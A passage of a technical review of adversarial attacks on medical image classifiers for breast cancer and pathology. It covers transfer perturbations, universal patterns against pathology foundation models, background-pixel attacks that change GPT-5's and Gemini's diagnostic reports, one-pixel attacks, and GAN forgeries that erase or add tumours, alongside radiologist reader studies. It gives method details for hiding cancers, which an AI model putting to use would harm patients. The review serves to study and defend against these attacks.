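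The target model received both exams, while the surrogate received only the current one because an attacker can more easily obtain a single-exam model. Both models used a Swin Transformer pre-trained on ImageNet. A transformer divides the image into small squares and repeatedly calculates how much each should influence the others, a step called attention.

Zhou and colleagues' attack takes 15 small FGSM-like steps on the surrogate to produce a series of altered images, then picks one by comparing them with the woman's earlier exam. In their data, the features of the two exams were closer together for healthy women (an average distance of 0.38) than for women with cancer (0.52). The attack therefore selects the image closest to the earlier exam to hide a cancer, and the one furthest away to create a false alarm. The perturbation size was 0.01 on images scaled from −1 to 1, which would be a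 little over one grey level.

The table gives the target's AUC under this attack and some standard ones. Zhou and colleagues also attacked a version of the target that they had retrained on a mix of clean and perturbed mammograms. The last column gives the results when the surrogate was a VGG network, which is convolutional, and the target was the original transformer.

| Attack | Target | Target after adversarial training | Target, VGG surrogate |
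|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.704 | 0.685 | 0.704 |
| FGSM | 0.405 | 0.584 | 0.546 |
| PGD | 0.289 | 0.573 | 0.461 |
| PGD-like steps with momentum | 0.297 | 0.570 | 0.446 |
| AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks | 0.308 | 0.585 | 0.514 |
| Zhou and colleagues' attack | 0.205 | 0.548 | 0.418 |

Comparing an exam with an earlier one gave no real protection. Ordinary PGD examples, made on a surrogate that had never used an earlier exam, lowered the AUC from 0.704 to 0.289. The new attack did better than the others when the surrogate and target were both transformers. With a VGG surrogate, its lead over the momentum attack was only 0.028, while its results varied by about 0.1 across the five test rounds. On the adversarially trained target, its lead was 0.022 and its results varied by about 0.04. In both cases, it may be no stronger than the standard attacks.

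Adversarial training helped, but it lowered AUC on clean images by about 0.02, and the retrained model's AUC under the attacks in the table was still between 0.55 and 0.59, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. The undefended model was also weak, with an AUC of 0.704 before any attack, and a better model might have been harder or easier to fool.

The conditions also favoured the attacker. The surrogate and target models were trained on images from the same cohort of women, and the PatchCamelyon experiment suggests that this makes attacks transfer better. To choose among the altered images, the attacker needs the woman's earlier mammogram and knowledge of whether she has cancer. A clinic that took both exams would have both, but an intruder who intercepted only the new file would not. Zhou and colleagues published the work in conference proceedings in 2026.

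### One pattern for many pathology models

Bortsova and colleagues advised developers not to rely on public components, but much of pathology now uses small classifiers built on public foundation models.

In *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) made a single pattern that disrupts many of these models. They intended it to work on models not used to make it, whereas Foote and colleagues tested their universal pattern on the network it came from. The work first appeared as a 2025 preprint, *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, and the journal version adds breast images, other kinds of network and whole slides.

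The attack does not use diagnoses. It starts with a blank pattern of 224 × 224 pixels, adds it to a few tiles and runs the original and altered tiles through a foundation model called UNI2-h. It then compares the two lists of features by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. PGD adjusts the pattern to make this similarity as low as possible while keeping every change within 20 grey levels.

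To help the pattern transfer to other models, the program blanks out a random half of it at each step and ignores the part of the gradient that passes through the model's attention calculations. Without these measures the pattern did more damage to UNI2-h and less to the other models, because it had adapted to peculiarities of UNI2-h. Making a pattern took 900 tiles and about 13 minutes on one graphics card.

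The main test used 7,180 tiles of colorectal tissue from 50 patients whose slides had not contributed to the pattern. The linear classifiers on top of the foundation models assigned each tile to one of nine tissue types, such as fat, muscle and tumour.

| Foundation model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| UNI2-h, on which the team made the pattern | 97.37% | 12.27% |
| Virchow2 | 97.23% | 25.52% |
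| Prov-GigaPath | 96.42% | 48.69% |

Guessing among nine types would give about 11% accuracy, so the UNI2-h classifier was almost useless after the attack. Four other foundation models also lost accuracy. Random noise with the same limit of 20 grey levels had almost no effect. An FGSM attack left the UNI2-h classifier at 67.2% accuracy and the Virchow2 classifier at 70.5%.

The perturbation is about eight times the size that Bortsova and colleagues used on tissue. Wang and colleagues describe the altered tiles as almost indistinguishable from the originals, but they did not ask pathologists to look for the pattern. Larger perturbation limits made the attack stronger and easier to see.

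#### What carries over to breast cancer

A breast classifier built on UNI2-h, Virchow2 or Prov-GigaPath uses the same features as the colorectal classifiers, so the pattern can corrupt its input too. The team suggests that the pattern works on so many models because it contains dark specks that, when magnified, resemble cell nuclei. Every pathology model relies on nuclei, and the false ones may interfere with all of these models. Nuclei are just as important in breast tissue. The team based this explanation on the pattern's appearance and did not test whether removing the specks would stop the transfer.

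The preprint's only test beyond colorectal tissue was on six tumour types, none of them breast. For the journal version, the team also applied the same pattern, unchanged, to images from two breast tissue collections, BACH and BreakHis, and reports severe performance losses for all the models. The main text gives no accuracies for the breast images, so the colorectal percentages should not be used as estimates for them.

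The pattern also worked on convolutional networks, although the team had made it on a vision transformer, a type of network that some researchers consider more robust. On lung and colon tissue, it reduced the accuracy of a classifier using KimiaNet from 92.75% to 46.89%. On tissue classification, it reduced the accuracy of the image-and-text model CONCH from 95.6% to 78.9%. In the earlier benchmark, FGSM at about 2.5 grey levels had hardly affected models of this type, probably more because the attack was small and weak than because the models were robust.

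The most clinically relevant result concerns SlideChat, a program that answers questions about whole slides. Its accuracy fell from 79.3% to 60.6% on whether a tumour has oestrogen receptors, which helps predict whether a woman with breast cancer will benefit from hormone treatment. It fell from 70.4% to 61.2% on progesterone receptors, but only from 54.2% to 49.1% across all the slide questions. Most breast cancers have oestrogen receptors, so a program that always answered "positive" might come close to 79.3%, which makes the starting accuracy less impressive than it looks. The team made this pattern on CONCH, which SlideChat uses to process its tiles, so they had full access to part of the target.

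The attack suits sabotage better than fraud because it scrambles features without aiming for a particular answer. In a nine-class test, scrambled features nearly always produce a wrong answer. In a two-class breast classifier, if the scrambled features all fell on the same side of the decision boundary, the classifier would call every tile cancer or every tile clean. The attacker could not choose which without testing the classifier first.

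Wang and colleagues also added the pattern to tiles after cutting them from the slide. The pattern has a visible grid that lines up with the squares into which a vision transformer divides each tile. Someone tampering with a stored slide would have to know where the program cuts the tiles, or make a pattern that works at any position.

### General vision-language models and mammograms

Some doctors and patients show medical images to general chatbots built on vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and reply in text. Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026), in *When Background Matters*, attacked six such models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the companies have since replaced. They used about 1,000 medical images of several kinds, including mammograms.

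The MedFocusLeak attack leaves the diagnostic region unchanged. A separate program outlines the lesion or organ, and the attack alters up to ten square areas of background by at most 16 grey levels. It computes these changes on surrogates used in place of the target model, which are four public versions of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. The changes move the features of the background towards those of a picture containing a false diagnosis and draw the surrogates' attention away from the lesion. The researchers then gave the altered image to the target model with the same question as before.

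GPT-4 compared the target model's reports on the original and altered images and scored each pair from 0 to 1 for how much a clinical detail had changed. The table shows the scores for mammograms alongside those of the best of five earlier attacks.

| Target | MedFocusLeak | Best earlier attack |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL 8B (open, general) | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B (open, general) | 0.77 | 0.70 |
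| GPT-5 (closed, general) | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (closed, general) | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| MedVLM-R1 (medical) | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| BioMedLlama-Vision (medical) | 0.29 | 0.22 |

GPT-5's average score of 0.49 does not mean that it misread 49% of the mammograms. GPT-4 was instructed to give scores of 0.7 and above only to successful attacks, and 0.4 to 0.6 to changes so small or unclear that they might be just rewording. The average could come from many such changes or from a mixture of complete reversals and failures. The score also compares two reports without checking either against the woman's real diagnosis, so if the first report was wrong, a change might even have corrected it.

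Chatbots often word the same answer differently when asked twice. Ghosh and colleagues fixed the settings that control this variation, but they report no score for two reports on the same unaltered mammogram, so it is unclear how much of the 0.49 would occur without an attack. Such variation less easily explains the higher scores for the two small open models. The gap between those models and GPT-5 also fits Bortsova and colleagues' findings if the open models resemble CLIP more closely than GPT-5 does, but nobody has measured that resemblance here.

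The changes were also visible. Three medical interns, supervised by a senior doctor, rated altered images of all types at an average of 3.5 out of 5 for quality, where 3 means a doctor can notice the changes but still interpret the image, and 5 means no visible difference. Ghosh and colleagues expect the attack to work less well on pathology slides than on mammograms, because much of a mammogram is background.

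*Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) also transferred perturbations to a commercial chatbot, GPT-4.1, but its medical case study used chest X-rays.

### Changing one pixel by repeated queries

Unlike all of these attacks, the one in *One-Pixel Attack Deceives Computer-Assisted Diagnosis of Cancer* (Korpihalkola, Sipola and colleagues, 2020) did not need a surrogate. It targeted a public IBM program that examines breast tissue for mitoses (dividing cells). The program takes a 64 × 64 pixel tile and returns a score between 0 and 1. Using someone else's finished program is a strength of the experiment.

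The one-pixel attack changes a single pixel out of 4,096 to any colour. It limits the number of pixels changed, so the usual ε does not apply. Five numbers describe each candidate: the pixel's two coordinates and its red, green and blue values. The search method, differential evolution, starts with a large set of candidates and uses the classifier to score the tile with each one. It then makes new candidates by adding a fraction of the difference between two candidates to the best one so far, and keeps those that do better.

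This worked on some tiles, but the winning pixels were often bright yellow and easy to spot against pink and purple tissue. In a follow-up, Korpihalkola, Sipola and Kokkonen, in *Color-Optimized One-Pixel Attack Against Digital Pathology Images*, added a penalty for conspicuous colours. To hide a mitosis, the search minimised

$$f = 0.6\,g + 0.4\,h$$

where *g* is the program's score for mitosis and *h* measures how far the pixel's colour is from the average of its eight neighbours. To create a false mitosis, they replaced *g* with 1 − *g* and changed the weights to 0.7 and 0.3.

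They tried to hide mitoses in 1,771 tiles that the program had originally scored at 0.90 or higher. The median score fell only from 0.98 to 0.94. Between a tenth and a fifth of the tiles ended up below 0.5, and the lowest reached 0.02. The successful pixels tended to be brown. They also tried to make the program detect mitoses in 2,849 normal tiles, but none reached 0.5. The highest score was 0.43, and 99% of the tiles stayed below 0.04. The program had classified all these tiles with high confidence before the attacks, so borderline tiles might be easier to change.

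The colour penalty made some attacks less successful, and nobody tested whether it made the changed pixels harder for people to notice. Korpihalkola and colleagues judged the pixels by eye and circled them in their figures. A brown pixel in red tissue is harder to find than a yellow one. The experiment used a format that preserves isolated pixels exactly, but slide files often use lossy compression, which blurs them.

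The search used 1,500 candidates and up to 20 rounds. If it scored each candidate once per round, attacking one tile could take about 30,000 queries. That was practical on the team's own server, where the 1,771 tiles took 36 hours. An insurer that received 30,000 copies of the same tile, each differing by one pixel, could easily notice the attack and stop it by returning only "yes" or "no" instead of a score.

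Hiding a mitosis also has less effect than the first paper's title suggests. Pathologists count mitoses to judge how fast a known cancer is growing, so missing one lowers the count but does not make the cancer look like healthy tissue. To change the grade of a tumour with many mitoses, an attacker might have to hide several in separate tiles, and each attempt succeeds 10 to 20% of the time. The review *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (2026) lists a one-pixel study of breast ultrasound, where a single reversed answer would matter more because the classifier judges the lesion itself.

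## Generated fake lesions and studies of human readers

Nearly all the attacks described so far leave the medical content of an image unchanged. Other researchers have built software that adds a tumour to an image of a healthy breast or replaces a real tumour with normal-looking tissue. Mirsky and colleagues built similar software for CT scans, and two other teams did so for mammograms and asked radiologists to look at the results.

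A forged lesion can be visible as long as it looks natural. A good forgery could deceive the radiologist as well as the classifier, and it should work on any competent classifier because it doesn't depend on the quirks of one model's weights. However, the software used to make it may leave visible traces.

### How the software paints and erases tumours

Both teams used a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator alters an image, and the discriminator scores how genuine an image looks. Training alternates between the two, so the discriminator gets better at separating real images from altered ones while the generator gets better at producing images that the discriminator scores as real.

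To train a generator to remove tumours, a developer feeds it mammograms that show cancer and trains a discriminator to distinguish its output from real healthy mammograms. The generator can score well only by removing whatever distinguishes the cancer images. Nobody has to mark the tumours or describe what they look like. Swapping the two sets of images produces a generator that adds tumours.

The generator also has to keep the patient's own breast, or it could produce the same healthy mammogram every time. In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (2021), the Pittsburgh team trained its generator to minimise

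$$L = -D\big(G(y)\big) + \frac{\lVert G(y) - y \rVert^2}{\lVert y \rVert^2}$$

where *y* is the original image, *G*(*y*) the altered one and *D* the discriminator's score. The first term falls as the altered image looks more genuine. The second is the sum of the squared pixel changes divided by the sum of the squared pixel values, so it rises as the generator changes more of the image.

This penalty allows changes that a limit on each pixel would rule out. Suppose a lesion covers 0.5% of the image and the generator changes every pixel in it by 40% of the image's typical brightness. The second term is then 0.005 × 0.4² = 0.0008. The change would amount to dozens of grey levels, but the penalty is small because the lesion is small.

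The Pittsburgh team first trained the generator to reproduce its input almost exactly, then gave the discriminator a head start, and finally trained both until the discriminator scored real and altered images almost equally. It trained a separate pair of networks for each direction.

### Radiologists' diagnoses of altered mammograms

Becker, Jendele and colleagues ran the earlier of the two experiments in *Injecting and removing malignant features in mammography with CycleGAN* (2018, published in a journal in 2019). A CycleGAN has two generators, one that turns healthy images into cancer images and one that does the opposite, each with its own discriminator. An image that goes through both generators should come back unchanged. This requirement keeps the anatomy in place and lets the developer train the system without pictures of the same breast with and without cancer.

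The team trained its software on 680 mammograms from 334 women in two public collections, INbreast and BCDR. The team counted INbreast images graded BI-RADS 3 or above as cancer, although grade 3 means "probably benign". Some of the features the software learned to add may therefore not have been signs of cancer.

The generator first learned to change overall brightness and contrast, then to add or remove glandular tissue, then to thicken the skin, and only later to add or remove masses. It tended to place new masses on top of existing islands of tissue. Added lesions generally looked more realistic than areas where it had removed one.

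The first experiment used images of only 256 × 256 pixels. After long training, a grid pattern appeared in the altered images, so the team used an earlier version of the network. Three radiologists looked at 30 original and 30 altered images. For each image, they rated from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to recall the woman, and said whether the image was genuine. They knew that a computer had modified some of the images, but not why.

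Becker and colleagues compared the ratings with each woman's original diagnosis. One radiologist's AUC fell from 0.85 on the originals to 0.63 on the altered images (*p* = 0.06). The other two had AUCs of 0.75 and 0.67 on the originals and did no worse on the altered images. The first radiologist was slightly better than chance at telling altered images from originals (AUC 0.66), and the others were not.

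The second experiment used images of 512 × 408 pixels, about three times as many as before. The three radiologists read 72 images, and this time all of them did worse at finding cancer on the altered ones. Their AUCs fell from 0.77–0.84 to 0.59–0.69. They also recognised the altered images easily, with AUCs of 0.92, 0.92 and 0.97.

Becker and colleagues attribute the easier detection to the higher resolution, which makes artefacts more visible. However, before the second round the radiologists had also learned the first round's results and roughly which artefacts to expect, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the larger images from the effect of this information.

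The fall in AUC also shows that the forgeries were only partly convincing. If the software had perfectly swapped the appearance of the two groups, a radiologist with an AUC of 0.84 on the originals would have scored 0.16 on the altered images, because the cancers would have looked healthy and the healthy breasts cancerous. That radiologist actually scored 0.60. The three radiologists were still slightly better than chance at identifying the women with cancer.

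A full-size digital mammogram can have about 65 times as many pixels as the larger images in this experiment. Radiologists in a clinic would therefore see far more detail than those in the experiment did, and the software would have to fake far more of it.

### The Pittsburgh forgeries and the classifier

The Pittsburgh team used images much closer to clinical size, at 1728 × 1408 pixels, which is almost twelve times as many pixels as in Becker and colleagues' larger images. Unlike Becker and colleagues, they also tested a classifier, a modified VGG11, which is a small relative of the network in the Yale experiments. The team split its cohort of 1,284 women and 4,346 images into 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. On the test set of 74 images with cancer and 364 without, the classifier's AUC was 0.82.

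The team then ran every test image through the appropriate generator, erasing cancers from positive images and adding them to negative ones. It counted how many of the classifier's correct answers changed.

| Original image | Correct before tampering | Answer changed by tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 44 of 74 (59.5%) | 42 of 44 (95.5%) |
| No cancer | 319 of 364 (87.6%) | 209 of 319 (65.5%) |
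| Both | 363 of 438 (82.9%) | 251 of 363 (69.1%) |

The overall figure of 69.1% is close to the figure for healthy images because most of the images were healthy. Erasing a cancer worked much more often than adding one. The rate for erasing cancers is based on 44 images, and the whole test set came from only about 128 women, so the true rate could easily be ten points lower. Results were similar at the smaller size of 1024 × 832 pixels, where the attack erased 38 of 43 cancers and turned 202 of 303 healthy images positive.

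The experiment was easier for the attacker than a real attack would be. The team trained the generators on the same hospital's training images as the classifier, and started the discriminator from a copy of the trained classifier to speed up training. The generators were therefore trained against a network similar to the one they later had to fool. The team suggests that an attacker could train on outside images instead, which is plausible, but it did not try this.

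The team also did not test how the generator changes an image when it isn't meant to change the diagnosis. Every altered image passed through a network that may smooth or sharpen fine detail. The team could have measured how many answers changed for that reason alone by running the test images through the generator from the first training stage, which only reproduced its input.

#### Whether the classifier made a mistake

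When software adds a convincing fake tumour to a mammogram and a classifier classifies the image as cancer, it has arguably read the image correctly. The Pittsburgh team's scoring fits this view. The team labelled each altered image according to its new appearance, and the classifier's AUC against those labels was 0.94, compared with 0.82 on real images. The diagnosis is still wrong, because the altered image doesn't match the woman's breast.

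A model trained to resist perturbations would still report a painted tumour, as it should. A developer could detect the attack only from evidence that someone had altered the image, such as a mismatch with an untouched copy.

The argument holds only if the painted areas look like tumours to a person. Because the discriminator began as a copy of the classifier, some of the generator's changes may affect this classifier but mean nothing to a radiologist. In that case the classifier did make a mistake, much as it would under an ordinary perturbation. The team did not check this, either by running the forgeries through a separately trained classifier or by asking radiologists for a diagnosis. Becker and colleagues did ask radiologists for a diagnosis, and their answers moved part of the way towards the forged one, but that study used different software and much smaller images.

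### What five radiologists noticed

The Pittsburgh team asked its five readers only whether each mammogram was real. All five worked in breast imaging, with experience ranging from less than a year to 14 years. They could answer "real", "not real" or "unsure", and they could not go back to earlier images.

The readers first viewed 100 mammograms they knew were real. They then viewed 100 more without being told that these were also real, and identified between 53% and 92% of them as real. In the third session, they judged 436 images, about half of them forged. In the fourth, for training, they viewed 100 sets of images, each with a real mammogram, its forged version and the difference between the two, but received no explanation. In the fifth session, they judged 440 new images, again about half of them forged.

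| Reader (years of experience) | Fakes caught, before training | Fakes caught, after | Real images recognised, before | Real images recognised, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (14) | 29% | 30% | 94% | 85% |
| 2 (13) | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 3 (12) | 35% | 51% | 100% | 97% |
| 4 (7) | 71% | 70% | 94% | 95% |
| 5 (under 1) | 44% | 27% | 61% | 65% |

Before training, the five readers each caught between 29% and 71% of the fakes, which is the range often quoted. After training, the range was 27% to 70%. The average share of fakes caught rose from 46% to 49%, while the average share of real images recognised as real fell from 83% to 78%. Overall accuracy was 64% both times.

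Only Reader 3 clearly learned to tell real images from fakes. Reader 2 caught more fakes after training but also rejected more real images, so this reader had become more suspicious rather than more accurate. Reader 5 ended up doing worse than random guessing. *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* concludes that training showed promise and helped the four more experienced readers with little downside, but the figures support this for only one of them.

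Neither experience nor reading time predicted success. The best reader, with seven years of experience, took about seven seconds per image in the third session. The least experienced reader took about 19 seconds and did worst overall.

Two of the readers also judged the smaller versions of the images and were more accurate overall on those. In Becker and colleagues' work, by contrast, the larger forgeries were easier to spot. The Pittsburgh generator may have been better at large images, so neither result supports a general rule about resolution.

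The results also provide more evidence about added tumours than removed ones, because 183 of the 221 fakes in the third session had a lesion added and only 38 had one removed. The readers detected between 24% and 68% of the fakes with a cancer removed, which would be the more dangerous forgeries.

A clinic would see far fewer fakes than these readers did, which makes catching them harder. Reader 4 caught 71% of the fakes and rejected 6% of the real images. If one mammogram in 1,000 were forged, a radiologist with the same rates who read 100,000 mammograms would flag 71 of the 100 fakes and about 5,994 genuine images. Only one flagged image in 85 would be a forgery, and staff would probably stop investigating long before they found one.

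Radiologists in a clinic also see the other view of the same breast, earlier mammograms and the woman's notes, which the readers lacked. A tumour visible from above but not from the side would raise questions, unless the attacker had altered both views consistently. But the Pittsburgh readers knew they were looking for fakes, while a radiologist reading screening mammograms has no reason to suspect one.

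### Newer generators and other X-rays

Image generators have improved since these experiments. Many now use diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from an image step by step and can then build a new picture from pure noise. *MAM-E*, a 2024 project, used them to make whole mammograms. A radiologist with 30 years of experience rated 53 images, about half of them real, and had an AUC of 0.49 at telling real from generated. That is no better than guessing, though it is one person's result on a small set. The project also painted lesions into healthy mammograms, but no radiologist assessed those.

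Garcia, Mourão and colleagues (2026), in *Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification*, used a diffusion model to erase lesions, in order to create extra training images for classifiers rather than to attack one. They trained the model on healthy mammograms only, then had it refill a marked box around a lesion. At each denoising step, the program restores the original tissue outside the box, with a matching amount of noise, and keeps the model's output only inside it. The new tissue therefore has to fit its surroundings and the rest of the breast stays unchanged, whereas a GAN that redraws the whole image can leave traces anywhere.

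A radiologist with more than 35 years of experience rated 70 of these images and 30 real healthy ones without knowing which were which. The images with erased lesions scored slightly lower for realism, but the ratings overlapped heavily, and real images often got only 2 or 3 out of 5. In a separate assessment by six radiologists, small lesions were erased more convincingly than large ones. If the same holds for an attacker's software, the easiest cancers to hide would be the small ones that screening is meant to find. Garcia and colleagues did not test whether the altered images would cause anyone to miss a cancer.

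Larger reader studies exist for other kinds of X-ray, but not for mammograms. Mickael Tordjman and colleagues published one in *Radiology* in 2026, which the journal's publisher, the Radiological Society of North America, summarises in *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI*. Seventeen radiologists from 12 centres looked at 264 X-rays, half of them made by AI. The X-rays were in two sets, one containing images of various body parts made with ChatGPT and the other containing chest X-rays from RoentGen, a diffusion model developed at Stanford.

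The radiologists first rated the technical quality of the ChatGPT set without knowing the purpose of the study. When asked afterwards whether they had noticed anything unusual, only 41% (presumably seven of the 17) mentioned AI-generated images. Once they knew that some images were synthetic, they classified 75% correctly on average, with individual scores from 58% to 92%. On the chest X-rays, scores ranged from 62% to 78%. As in Pittsburgh, years of experience made no difference.

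The 41% and 75% figures can't be compared directly, because 41% is a share of radiologists and 75% is a share of images. They still suggest how much detection depends on readers suspecting a fake. The images were also entirely synthetic, whereas a forger who edits a real mammogram would leave most of it unchanged.

In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used two general-purpose image models from OpenAI and Google to make fake chest X-rays showing disease. Four radiologists caught 56.1% of the fakes made from a text description alone, but only 34.0% of those made from a text description and a real, normal chest X-ray. They wrongly called 7.6% of genuine X-rays synthetic. The study did not train the models specially for radiology, so a forger might no longer need the expertise or the hospital data that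 the Pittsburgh team had.

Several radiologists together may spot synthetic images better than one. In *Eyes Tell the Truth* (2025), another study of synthetic X-rays, radiologists individually recognised 74% of the synthetic images and 86% of the real ones, but reached 96.7% accuracy when they voted. Many screening programmes already use two readers, but they decide whether to recall the woman, not whether the image is genuine.

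### Whether a human in the loop removes the danger

A radiologist who works alongside the program could in principle overrule a wrong answer. The Pittsburgh researchers suggest that experts may easily catch an attack with invisible noise, because the program's answer no longer matches the image. The pathologist in Foote and colleagues' experiment labeled perturbed tiles much as before, but never saw the network's answers.

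Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested readers who did see an AI program's answers. Automation bias is the tendency to go along with a machine's suggestion despite contrary evidence. Ten readers from the UK's NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years of experience, read 60 screening exams without AI. Six weeks later they read the same exams with Lunit, a commercial program that marks any area it scores 10 or more out of 100 for suspicion. The full paper appeared in *Radiology* in July 2026.

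The researchers deliberately included many exams that the program had gotten wrong. It had missed the cancer in 14 and raised a false alarm in another 14. It had been right about 26 cancers and six healthy women. The table converts the median percentages for the wrong suggestions into numbers of exams.

| Program's error | Median reader without AI | Median reader with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a cancer (14 exams) | Found 71%, or 10 cancers | Found 39%, or 5 to 6 cancers |
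| False alarm (14 exams) | Cleared 21%, or 3 women | Cleared 39%, or 5 to 6 women |

The readers were experienced specialists, yet a typical reader missed almost half of the cancers they had found unaided in the same images.

Surprisingly, readers cleared more healthy women when the program wrongly marked something. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one exam that suggests a possible reason. The program marked three areas on a normal mammogram, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers recalled the woman without AI, but only two did with it. Readers may have found the low scores reassuring.

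Both results could also have occurred if the readers had become more reluctant to recall anyone in the second round, because they would then have missed more cancers and cleared more healthy women, whatever the program marked. The design can't rule this out, since everyone read without AI first and with AI second, and no group read twice without AI. Eye tracking gives the study's explanation some support. In the exams with missed cancers, the readers' gaze settled on fewer points per second with AI (0.44) than without it (0.47), and Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that correct suggestions did not alter how they looked at the images. But this 6% difference is small next to the fall in cancers found. Hall also lists the study's acknowledged limits, which include the use of one company's software and readers with little previous experience of AI.

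An earlier experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues found a similar effect with a different design. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes the experiment, in which 27 radiologists assigned BI-RADS grades to 50 mammograms after seeing suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers graded 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

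The same kind of program can help radiologists when it works properly. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), 12 breast screening radiologists read 150 mammography exams with and without AI. According to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, AI support raised their AUC from 0.93 to 0.97, and they spent more time on the areas it marked and less on the rest of the breast. A radiologist who uses such a program every day has good reason to trust it, and an attacker could exploit that trust.

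None of these experiments involved an attack. The 14 cancers that Lunit missed were difficult for the program, and some were probably difficult for people too. An attacker could make a program miss a large, obvious tumour, but a radiologist might report it anyway. The figure of 39% may therefore be too pessimistic for conspicuous cancers. It is the best available estimate for faint cancers, and an attacker who wanted to hide a cancer reliably would do better to choose a faint one.

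A radiologist would probably be a better safeguard against false alarms. In Taib and colleagues' study, wrong marks did not lead to more recalls. But *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, which tested nine readers on brain scans, found that false marks influenced inexperienced readers. They rated 63% of the falsely marked scans as unremarkable without the marks and 23% with them. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both times.

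Clinics could limit the harm from a perturbed image by having radiologists record their own reading before they see the program's. This would not help against a forged image, because the radiologist would be reading the forgery too, and any agreement with the program would seem to confirm the false result.

Further tests would normally reveal that a tumour added to an image was fake, because they would find nothing. If someone convincingly erased a real tumour, there would be no further tests, and by the time the hospital learned of the cancer, it might look like a tumour that had grown since the last exam.

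## Analyses of why medical image classifiers are fragile

Attackers can flip the predictions of all kinds of image classifiers, but several teams have argued that medical ones are easier to fool. They attribute this to oversized networks, textured or standardised images, small datasets and a reliance on fine detail that doctors ignore. Most of the evidence comes from retinal images, skin images and chest X-rays. Only the research on fine detail used mammograms.

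### A comparison with everyday photographs

Ma, Niu and colleagues made the fullest case in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2019; journal version 2021). They retrained ResNet-50 networks, pre-trained on ImageNet, for three two-class tasks: finding diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, a collapsed lung in chest X-rays and melanoma in skin photographs. The table shows their white-box results at ε = 0.004, which is about one grey level, or half of one if they measured ε after rescaling the pixels from −1 to 1.

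| | Retinas | Chest X-rays | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC before attack | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy before attack | 91.0% | 94.0% | 87.6% |
| Accuracy after FGSM | 1.2% | 1.9% | 30.0% |
| Accuracy after PGD | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% |

The chest X-ray classifier performed poorly before any attack. Its AUC was 0.61 despite 94% accuracy, which suggests that most of the test images showed healthy lungs and that the network had learned little about collapsed lungs.

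Ma and colleagues conclude that medical images are much easier to attack than photographs like those in ImageNet, which they say often need changes of more than eight grey levels. That figure comes from another group's targeted attacks, whereas their own attacks were untargeted. An ImageNet classifier usually chooses among 1,000 labels, so causing any error is easier than forcing a particular wrong label. Ma and colleagues did not report results for the same untargeted attack on an ImageNet classifier, which would have been a fairer comparison.

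But aiming for a chosen label may not explain the whole gap. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) shrank the same photographs to several sizes and attacked several network designs at each size. Targeted attacks needed only modestly larger changes than untargeted ones, and the difference was smaller for larger images.

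### The effect of image size alone

Comparisons with smaller images are even less fair. Joel and colleagues compared their medical models with classifiers for MNIST digits, which are 28 pixels wide, and CIFAR-10 photographs, which are 32 pixels wide, but their mammogram crops were 116 pixels wide.

The linear classifier from the start of this report shows how much image size can matter. Suppose we build such a classifier for images of different sizes and want ordinary images to score in the same range at every size. If pixel values vary independently, the mean weight *m* has to shrink in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of values. The shift that an attacker can cause is ε × *m* × *n*, so it grows in proportion to √*n*. The table starts from the earlier example, with weights of 0.01 at 224 × 224 pixels, and gives the change per pixel that would lower a cancer's score from 95%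 to 50%.

| Image | Pixel values | Shift from ε = 0.004 | Change needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST size, 28 × 28 | 784 | 0.43 | 6.9 grey levels |
| CIFAR-10 size, 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 0.86 | 3.5 grey levels |
| Common network input, 224 × 224, colour | 150,528 | 6.0 | 0.5 grey levels |
| Large mammogram, 1728 × 1408 | 2,433,024 | 24 | 0.12 grey levels |

Classifiers with the common input size are seven times as fragile as those for CIFAR-10 and 14 times as fragile as those for MNIST by this calculation, which uses nothing specific to medicine. Classifiers for single-channel crops 116 pixels wide would be about four times as fragile as those for MNIST and twice as fragile as those for CIFAR-10.

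Neighbouring pixels in real pictures are not independent, which could weaken the effect. If we enlarged a picture by copying each pixel into a block of four, a classifier could give each copy a quarter of the weight and would be no easier to attack. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves the square-root rule for many standard networks, but only at the start of training, when their weights are still random. The experiments by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues are better evidence for trained networks because they varied the size of the pictures but not the subject. The change an attack needed to reach a given success rate fell steadily as resolution rose.

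The researchers could not explain why the classifiers are fragile. A popular theory holds that almost every point in a space with very many dimensions lies close to a class boundary. The theory assumes that the images of each class spread widely through the space, but the researchers found that real image classes occupy a share of it that shrinks exponentially as resolution rises.

#### Classes, accuracy and units

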